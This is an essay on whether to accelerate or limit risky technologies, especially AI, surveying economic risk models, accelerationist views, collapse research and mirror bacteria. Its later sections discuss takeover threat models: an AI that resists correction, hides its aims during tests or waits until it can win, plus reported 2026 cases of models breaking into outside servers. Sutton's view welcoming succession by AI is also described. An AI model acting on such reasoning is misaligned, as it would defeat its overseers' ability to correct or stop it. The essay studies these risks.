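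Wildavsky answered such worries by arguing that people cannot identify catastrophic trials in advance. He argued that if they refuse every trial that might be catastrophic, they will be poorer and know less when an unforeseen danger arrives. This argument is persuasive when many technologies are suspect, but less so when people have a specific reason to suspect a particular step, as Australian critics did with introducing the cane toad.

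Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, also favour resilience, but they are not accelerationists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They regard a catastrophic takeover by AI as speculative and oppose drastic measures to prevent one. If powerful models were confined to a few licensed companies, for example, a flaw in one model could affect everybody who depended on it. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and computer networks, and they want governments to require more reporting from developers and to protect whistleblowers.

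Narayanan and Kapoor think caution is often justified in hospitals and other high-stakes settings, and they do not call for speed here. They recommend resilience partly because it would be useful even if their forecast were wrong. Resilience would also be useful to an accelerationist, but it is compatible with slowing down. They disagree with people who fear a takeover mainly about whether AI could gain enough power to take over before its operators noticed and intervened.

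### Losing control would be no loss

A few accelerationists expect people to lose control and do not mind. In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism and technology as a single process that feeds its own growth and will eventually leave humans behind. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote with relish in *Meltdown* (1994). Andreessen borrowed Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" for his manifesto but insisted that the machine "works for us".

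Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Many followers want cheap energy, free markets and powerful AI for human benefit. They consider the risk of extinction negligible and think competition among many AI systems would contain it better than a government could.

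The movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), goes further, starting from a theory by the physicist Jeremy England that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use more of it. The founders see life, intelligence and markets as products of this tendency, and conclude that civilisation should keep growing and using more energy. They say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and some expect minds to move into machines to reach the stars.

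Even if England's theory is right, it does not follow that anyone should help the process along. Physics can describe what matter tends to do, but not whether the result is good or how fast it ought to happen. A forest fire also uses up a lot of energy, and that does not make it good. Verdon's followers could say that they value growth and intelligence for their own sake and use physics only to learn which civilisations will last. That position is coherent, but it is an ordinary moral preference, and people who care more about their children than about energy use have no reason to adopt it.

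Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, has made a more careful argument. In a 2023 talk he urged people to prepare for succession to AI and not to resist it. He set out the reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. Humanity has no single authority and no shared view of how to run the world.
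2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession by AI is inevitable. To show that it would be no loss, he also needs the premise that people can regard AI systems as their offspring and take pride in what the systems achieve, much as parents do.

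But children feel pain and affection roughly as their parents do, while nothing guarantees that an AI system would feel anything or want anything worth wanting. And few parents would be proud of children who killed them. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* addresses the worry about feeling by claiming that "zombie" intelligences, ones without consciousness, would lose out in evolution to conscious ones, but nobody has shown this. Chess programs already beat every human player without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything.

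### If someone proved that the threshold was irreversible

Suppose researchers proved that once AI systems pass a certain level of ability, people can never regain control of them. The proof would not show how soon developers might reach that level or how the systems would behave afterwards, but it would weaken some of these arguments far more than others.

| Argument | View of the risk | Would it survive the proof? |
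|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Andreessen dismisses it | Only if disaster stays very unlikely or delay would not prevent it |
| Nobody can steer technology | Control over the general course was never available | As a prediction, but not as a reason to hurry |
| A rival would win | Trump denies it, while others accept it as the lesser evil | Depends on who would gain control |
| People learn from mistakes | Wildavsky and Thierer accept risks that people can correct | Up to the threshold, but not at it |
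| Losing control is no loss | Land and Sutton expect humans to lose control | Yes, for anyone indifferent to what replaces humanity |

If humanity is bound to cross the threshold eventually, proof that control cannot be regained afterwards makes the years before it more valuable, because only then can people affect what follows. Such proof might lead someone who believes the crossing is inevitable to support delay. The founders of Mechanize would probably still favor acceleration, because they doubt that superintelligent AI would be hostile and the proof would not settle that question.

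The rivalry argument relies on its own irreversible threshold. The Los Angeles Times reported a belief among AI scholars that whichever country loses the race to superintelligence will never catch up. If the proof concerned a country falling permanently behind, it would strengthen the case for racing. But if it showed that AI systems would escape both Chinese and American control, winning would be worth much less, and the two governments would be closer to the stag hunt.

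Any such proof matters even for Sutton's view, which might seem the safest from it because he does not ask people to keep control for ever. His argument depends heavily on what the successors are like, and if people hand over to the wrong ones, by his standards or anyone else's, they cannot take the decision back. Someone who looks forward to worthy successors therefore has a reason to keep control until they know what they are handing over to, and only people who would accept any successor at all can ignore the threshold.

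## Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

Delaying a dangerous step gives people time to prepare for it, but it also exposes them for longer to the dangers they already face. Economists and philosophers have built models to work out which effect is larger. The answer depends on whether a risk accumulates over time or comes from a single step.

Accumulating risk, also called state risk, grows for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. Each year that nuclear missiles stay on alert, for example, adds a little to the chance of accidental war. One-time risk, also called transition risk, comes from taking a particular step, such as switching on an AI system that its makers may be unable to control.

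Faster progress reduces risk that builds up over time, because it shortens the dangerous period. If that period lasts 50 years and carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, humanity has a 78% chance of getting through it. If faster progress ends the period after 25 years, the chance rises to 88%. But if the danger comes from a single experiment with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through is 90% whether scientists run the experiment now or in 25 years, unless someone uses the delay to make it safer.

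### How long should a dangerous step wait?

Suppose a step carries a 10% risk of permanent loss today, and each year of preparation cuts that risk by a tenth, to 9% after one year, 8.1% after two and so on. Until people take the step, other dangers carry a 0.2% risk of permanent loss each year. A successful step ends those dangers. After a delay of T years, the chance that humanity comes through everything is

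0.998^T × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9^T)

where 0.998^T is the chance of surviving the wait and the part in brackets is the chance of surviving the step.

| Delay | Survives the wait | Survives the step | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 years | 99.0% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 16 years | 96.8% | 98.1% | 95.1% |
| 30 years | 94.2% | 99.6% | 93.8% |
| 60 years | 88.7% | almost 100% | 88.7% |

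Survival is most likely with a delay of about 16 years. At that point, another year of preparation would improve the odds of surviving the step by slightly less than 0.2%, while the other dangers would lower the odds of survival by 0.2%. Any delay between 10 and 25 years gives a result within a percentage point of the best one, but a delay of more than about 52 years is worse than none.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) derived the general rule that people should delay deploying AGI as long as preparation improves the odds of survival faster than other dangers reduce them. In the paper's example, preparation at first improves the odds by about 1.2% a year. If other dangers reduce them faster than that, no delay is worthwhile.

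Delay is also not worthwhile if preparation cuts the risk by less than about 1.8% a year. If it cuts the risk by 5% a year, the best delay is 19 years. If it halves the risk every year, the best delay is 5 years, because most of the risk is soon removed. Waiting helps here by making the step safer, whereas quasi-option value comes from learning whether to take the step at all.

The assumption that a successful step ends every other danger favours speed. If the step only halved those dangers, the best delay would be about 22 years. If it left them unchanged, waiting would add nothing to the total risk, because people would face the same yearly danger before and after the step.

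Binder also points out that whoever controls the step may not be thinking of humanity as a whole. A government that fears a nuclear attack might estimate its own danger at 1% a year. In the example, it would wait about 16 months instead of 16 years, and take the step while the risk was still 8.7%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase the total risk if it makes the step just safe enough for a frightened government to take, but still too dangerous for everyone else.

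### Whose survival counts

The example treats human survival as the only goal, so it ignores any good things people miss while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason for ignoring them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated how many people could live happily if humanity settled the galaxies around our own. Even on his most cautious figures, each second of delay means that more than ten trillion people who could have lived never will.

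Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, despite this seemingly overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste only about 1% of the time available. Reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay at least that long. By this standard, the 16-year delay in the example is easily justified, because it reduces the risk by five percentage points.

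Bostrom's conclusion holds only for people who value lives that might never begin and who do not discount the distant future steeply. He accepted that anyone who cares only about people already alive would have to weigh those people's risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age first.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what such a person should want. He compares humanity, deciding whether to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), to a heart patient considering risky surgery, since everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. He objects to comparing the launch to Russian roulette, because a roulette player who refuses to play is safe.

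In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below about 33%.

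That calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait for the technology to become safer, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate now and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. With the worked example's 10% risk, falling by a tenth each year, it comes to 0.54. People who count only the living should therefore not wait at all, while people who want to maximise humanity's chance of survival should wait 16 years. They agree about how dangerous the technology is and how fast it is getting safer. But the living die at 2.5% a year, more than twelve times the rate of the dangers that threaten humanity as a whole.

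Higher risks justify some delay even for people alive today. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months when the initial risk is 20% and 9.4 years when it is 50%. The best delay also depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. With the same initial risk of 50%, it is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, but there should be no delay if the risk falls by only 1% a year.

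A gain in average life expectancy can hide a high risk of death. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would raise the average from 40 years to 56, yet few people would agree to it. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he accounts for this by valuing each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, the recommended delays grow, but usually not by much. In one version that also discounts the future and assumes life is twice as good after the launch, the recommended delay at a 50% risk rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

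The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or very ill has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy young person has time to wait. The case for speed also depends on there being no other way to keep people alive. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years if ordinary medicine were about to cut the rate of ageing by 90%.

He does not always recommend launching as soon as possible. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so he suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause is useful only if developers are willing to act on what they learn from the tests. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret military programmes or become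 a permanent ban.

Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls Bostrom's paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom favours more speed than most people who worry about extinction, but he deliberately left future generations out of his analysis and says that it does not by itself support any policy. His 2003 argument still applies for anyone who counts future generations.

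### What wealth is worth

Faster progress also makes people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that could justify. He imagines an AI system that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He measures the value of a year of life in years of spending. Economists commonly value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and an average American spends about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of spending.

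People should keep using the AI as long as

g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life. At the start, δ × v is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%, so they should use it. As they get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive means more, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, which also measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If relative risk aversion is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer, at a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI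 is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, they should never switch it on in either case, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off, and nobody knows the true figure. In a second model, he avoids using them by calculating the largest one-time risk worth taking. That model assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

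| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. The case for acceleration is therefore much weaker if it rests on abundance than if it rests on cures. But the poor still have a lot to gain from money, so they could reasonably accept risks that the rich would refuse.

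In this model, counting future people more heavily can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. With a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited wealth, this weighting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, this weighting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live twice as long.

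Much of the apparent contradiction between that result and *Astronomical Waste* comes from the choices being compared. Jones compares using AI at a given risk with never having it, while Bostrom considered having the same future a little later and more safely. Jones notes that waiting may be better if the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses and later found an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is better in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, because the survivors in the second case can rebuild and have children.

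### Growing out of danger

Jones and Bostrom study the decision to use one dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask what happens when technology as a whole advances faster. They define the hazard rate as the chance of existential catastrophe in a given year, and at first assume that it depends only on how advanced technology is. If the hazard rates for all future years add up to X, the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

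If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level of technology, so it faces half the risk at each level. This is true even if the next few decades are the most dangerous ever. But if technology stops advancing while some danger remains, the same yearly risk continues forever and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again, and they might be less lucky.

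In this model, faster progress can save humanity only if advanced technology eventually becomes very safe. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and going faster may just bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety to improve. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need what these produce, while rich societies can afford to give up some consumption for safety. The hazard rate could therefore rise and later fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have found for pollution. In their model, this makes long-term survival possible only if relative risk aversion is above 1. That assumption makes them hopeful about economic growth in general, although it makes Jones cautious about gambling on AI.

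In one numerical example, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving and faces a 0.1% risk each year. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points. A reckless AI project that added a one-time risk of 2% would more than cancel this modest gain.

The argument is weaker when danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose researchers finish a set of risky experiments in 10 years instead of 20. If working twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same. If the yearly risk rises by only half, the total falls by a quarter. But if rushed laboratories skip their checks and the yearly risk quadruples, the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress could raise or lower this kind of risk, and that if the experiments were the only danger, never running them would be safest.

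They also assume that governments respond sensibly as the danger grows, though they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do much too little. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. If governments neglect such opportunities, greater wealth may not buy the expected safety.

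Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* states the conclusion more strongly, saying that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". But a proof that permanent stagnation is fatal does not rule out a temporary pause in one technology, although a business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took the paper to mean that a pause merely lengthens humanity's exposure to danger. In the worked example, stopping for ever also leads to certain disaster, yet a 16-year delay gives the best chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer in their model.

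*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same economics. If richer societies are right to care more about safety, today's rich countries may already have reason to put it ahead of faster growth.

### Changing the order of inventions

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed applies when every technology advances together. They point out that encouraging vaccine development while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of a pandemic more than any change in overall speed. Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in 2002. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) describes it as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer.

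In the worked example, the best delay is 16 years, which gives a 95.1% chance of survival. If better-funded safety research cut the risk of the step by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best delay would fall to 11 years and the chance of survival would rise to 97.0%. If better defences against pandemics and war instead halved the other dangers, the best delay would rise to 22 years and the chance of survival to 96.9%.

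Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has popularised a similar idea among people who dislike both pauses and unlimited acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants to accelerate technology but favour the kinds that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. He worries that superintelligent AI built in the wrong way could kill people or disempower them irreversibly, but he also doesn't want a central authority to gain too much power in the name of preventing that. 80,000 Hours reported that his essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive technology.

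Critics object that nobody can reliably tell defensive technology from offensive technology. A vaccine protects the public, but it could also protect the soldiers of a government that planned to release the disease. A country with a missile shield might be more willing to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Software that finds security flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Even research on AI safety can have this problem, as Binder's example of the frightened government shows. A method that makes AI systems more obedient also makes them more useful, which may encourage companies to build stronger ones sooner.

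These examples show that whole fields of science can't be sorted into safe and dangerous, but some individual projects are much easier to judge. Testing sewage for new diseases gives early warning of an outbreak and offers very little to someone who wants to start one. Air filters in hospitals also protect people while being of little use to an attacker. A rough test is whether a technology would still make people safer if their enemies had it too. Air filters easily pass this test, but a missile shield may not. The test is less useful for a technology whose main uses nobody has thought of yet.

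General-purpose AI is probably the hardest technology to classify, since the same model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen. A developer can still influence who uses a model first. For example, a company whose model is unusually good at finding security flaws could give it to the maintainers of important software a few months before anyone else, so they can fix the worst flaws. That head start helps only if the maintainers act in time and no rival releases a similar model first.

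## Why do others want limits fixed before the threshold?

Giving defenders a head start can make some mistakes less damaging, but people still have to survive the others and correct them. Defenders of boundaries doubt that this will always be possible. Their argument runs:

1. Some losses would be permanent.
2. People can learn from a mistake only if somebody is left who can correct it.
3. They may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.
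4. They therefore have to decide beforehand where to stop.

Much of this reasoning comes from Bostrom (2002). *Existential Risks* divides the dangers facing humanity as a whole into endurable and terminal ones. Bostrom called a ten-year Nazi-style empire endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. A terminal disaster would kill everyone or cripple humanity for good. People learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and reactor accidents by living through many of them, which is impossible with terminal disasters. Bostrom concluded that the usual approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", cannot work for terminal dangers, so people must pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

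Ord (2020) makes the same argument for a wider readership in *The Precipice*. He counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds, and a society locked into a terrible form. He leaves out new dark ages because people could recover from them.

One of Ord's stories illustrates the third premise. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small depth charges as warning shots to make a Soviet submarine surface. The submarine secretly carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, out of radio contact and thinking war might have begun, ordered his crew to prepare it, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough for a launch on any of the other three submarines in the group. But the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board, and he refused. The Americans had come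 close to starting a nuclear war without knowing they were near any threshold.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why he thinks permanence matters so much. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps a billion years. Someone who counts only people now alive would call the second war about 1% worse than the first. Bostrom replies that there are other reasons to want to prevent extinction, such as loyalty to projects that earlier generations began, like science and art, which would end with humanity.

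### Would people recover from a collapse?

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors would rebuild. Bostrom expects that they eventually would, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why the survivors wouldn't rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that recovery need not bring back today's institutions.

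Luisa Rodriguez thinks a collapse would be fairly unlikely to lead to extinction within about a generation, even if a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people, wrecked infrastructure and temporarily cooled the climate. That would leave about 800,000 survivors, who could live on stored food while they learned to farm and fish. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

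Part of Rodriguez's reasoning is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that extinction would be more likely if they were linked. A drought in one region doesn't affect the others, but a hostile AI system or a microbe that kept spreading could reach group after group. Most of her cases are disasters that do their damage and then stop, so they are less reassuring about technologies that would still be active.

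Surviving is also easier than rebuilding. Jehn (2024) estimates in *How long until recovery after collapse?* that people reduced to hunting and gathering would need about 5,000 years to return to an industrial society, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach something like medieval England and 500 to industrialise. These are typical times under good conditions. He is least sure about the last step, because industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and people have since burned much of the coal that was easy to reach. But survivors could melt down metal from the ruins.

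Riris, Silva and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to study 154 population downturns over 30,000 years (*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, 2024). The median downturn lasted 98 years. Populations that had suffered downturns more often withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. But 86% of the downturns ended before the population was back to its earlier level. All of them were also regional, so neighbours could move in or trade with the survivors, which nobody could do after a worldwide collapse.

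More pessimistically, Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that today's systems are so fast and interconnected that a future collapse would probably be global, swift and irreversible. He doesn't regard every past collapse as a disaster. According to *The people's history of collapse*, an essay on his book, skeletons suggest that most people became taller and healthier after some Bronze Age states fell, because their rulers had been taking so much from them. The fall of Rome was worse for people who depended on distant markets, as almost everyone does today.

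Repeated collapses could make a permanent one likely, even if civilisation can usually recover. In one scenario simulated in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), civilisation collapses nearly ten times in 1,000 years. If each collapse had a 10% chance of being permanent, humanity would have about a 35% chance of recovering from ten in a row.

This research doesn't show that people would certainly recover from a collapse, but it makes collapse a weak example of permanent loss. The case for fixing limits in advance is stronger for dangers that would themselves prevent recovery.

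### One attempt at superhuman AI

An AI system that could stop people from correcting it would be such a danger. The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that AI will surpass human ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods.

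Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot fix safety failures as they go along. Developers test their safety methods on systems too weak to defeat them. If a method fails, they notice the bad behaviour and retrain the system or switch it off. Sooner or later, somebody builds a system that could prevent this. The methods then have to work on a system unlike any they have worked on before, and developers cannot try again if the methods fail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot repair once it is in space.

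They accept that the first AI system can be imperfect, since developers could make many mistakes on weaker systems and correct them all. But it is unclear how much those corrections would teach developers about a system able to escape. If a method worked on 1,000 systems without a failure, a statistician could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of systems of that kind. A system able to escape would be of a different kind, because it could do things that the others could not. It might also have hidden its aims during tests because it understood what the tests were for.

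This argument also assumes that the system would want to prevent correction and that no other system or institution could stop it. A reader who rejects either assumption can accept all the claims about testing and still not expect a catastrophe. The AI system might also have only one attempt, since people would probably shut it down if it tried to take over and failed. A system that is unsure of winning therefore has a reason to wait, which could give people more time to find the problem but could also mean that they see nothing wrong until the system is ready.

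### Would people get a warning?

The founders of Mechanize doubt that there will be a sharp break between AI systems that people can correct and ones that they can't. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the idea of continuous progress more precise by predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. If he is right, AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. People would see weaker systems misbehave, and no system would be too far ahead for the others to help contain it.

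Events in 2026 support the claim that there will be warnings. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Meta described a similar case in August. People had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so those cases are weaker evidence of how the models would behave in normal use. But the incidents showed, before superintelligence existed, that AI systems could break into places their developers had not told them to enter.

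AI passes through the range of human ability faster in some tasks than in others. MIRI points out that computers took about a year to go from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Progress in chess was much slower. Programs played at club level by the late 1960s, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

Even steady progress can have a sudden effect. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.99 times the size of the last, 100 neutrons will dwindle to none after 1,000 generations. If each is 1.01 times the size of the last, they will grow to about 2.1 million. A small, smooth increase in this ratio can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Similarly, an AI system might be only slightly more capable than the one before it and still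 be the first that could win a conflict with its operators.

The same example also shows how people can approach a threshold safely. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they added uranium and graphite layer by layer, measured the neutrons as they went and predicted when the reaction would sustain itself. They also had control rods ready. They could do this because they understood the physics well enough to know what to measure and how to interpret the readings. AI developers have many measurements of what their systems can do, but no theory for predicting the score at which a system could escape correction.

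A warning also has to come early enough for governments to act on it. After British scientists reported the ozone hole, governments took two years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which was unusually quick. According to ABC News, Amodei warned in September 2026 that a large group of AI agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. If he is right, a treaty negotiated as quickly as the Montreal Protocol would come too late.

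The main reason for putting a limit well short of the threshold is that stopping takes time. Suppose some measure of dangerous ability doubles every six months, and companies and governments need two years to stop after deciding to. The ability will double four times in those two years, so they have to decide when it is a sixteenth of the dangerous level, or earlier if they aren't sure where that level is. If they could stop within six months, they could wait until it reached half. Preparing to stop quickly would therefore let developers go further before stopping, which should appeal to people on both sides.

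### Bill Joy and self-replicating technologies

Calls for such limits are older than today's AI. In April 2000, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He worried about genetic engineering, intelligent robots and nanotechnology, especially tiny machines that could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but he thought small groups might one day use these newer technologies with little more than knowledge, and that a single accident or attack could spread until nobody could stop it. He warned that the "fail-safe point is rapidly approaching" and proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge.

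Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy saw the technology clearly but overlooked the people around it. They listed predictions that had failed for that reason. In 1940 a physicist had promised uranium-powered homes and cars. In 1974 experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and shoppers intervened. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and dealing with contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions.

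They also argued that nothing replicates on its own. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of them. Early self-copying machines would be fragile and need carefully controlled surroundings, which people could change. Exaggerated fears do harm too. Thomas Malthus wrongly calculated that population would outgrow food, and nineteenth-century Britain used his calculation to justify its harsh Poor Laws.

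Brown and Duguid were right that there was time. Self-copying nanomachines still do not exist, and a broad halt to genetic engineering in 2000 might have prevented the gene therapies that now treat sickle-cell disease. But they misjudged how long their reassurance would hold for AI, which can now prove mathematical theorems. They had written that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language skills and common sense, and reported that robotics experts rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero on a scale of five.

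Brown and Duguid's account of how society adapts is less opposed to Joy's view than it looks. Genetically modified crops met resistance because some people raised the alarm before the harm had happened, as Joy was doing. Brown and Duguid rejected his despair and the idea that it would be enough for scientists to refuse dangerous work. But people can stop a crop after farmers have planted it, while a limit on something nobody could contain has to come before its first release.

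### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in the journal *Science* for such a limit on mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least ten years. Some of them had wanted to try, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

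They worry that other organisms would have few defences against mirror bacteria. The human immune system has to cut bacterial proteins into pieces to recognise many infections, and its enzymes fit proteins of the normal form. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror ones, and many antibiotics would probably fail. Mirror bacteria might still find enough food, because some nutrients have no handedness and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. They could not digest much of the other food around them, which once seemed a good reason not to worry. The scientists concluded that mirror bacteria might spread through soil and water and fatally infect many plants and animals, including people.

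Brown and Duguid point out that replication depends on the environment. They mention a seaweed that spread rapidly off France and California because it found a suitable place with no predators. Their point isn't reassuring when applied to mirror bacteria, which might find such a place almost everywhere. A microbe that can live in soil also would not die out after killing its hosts.

The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not want to stop research on mirror-image molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2025 biologists discussed the proposal at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a worldwide moratorium that year, but none of these recommendations is binding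 on laboratories.

Biologists still disagree about how early to stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help chemists produce mirror-image drugs, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Some researchers who make mirror-image molecules think the danger is too distant to justify restricting their work. A mirror bacterium might also do badly against ordinary ones, which have had billions of years to adapt. Researchers can't safely release one to find out, but they can safely test parts of the argument, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins.

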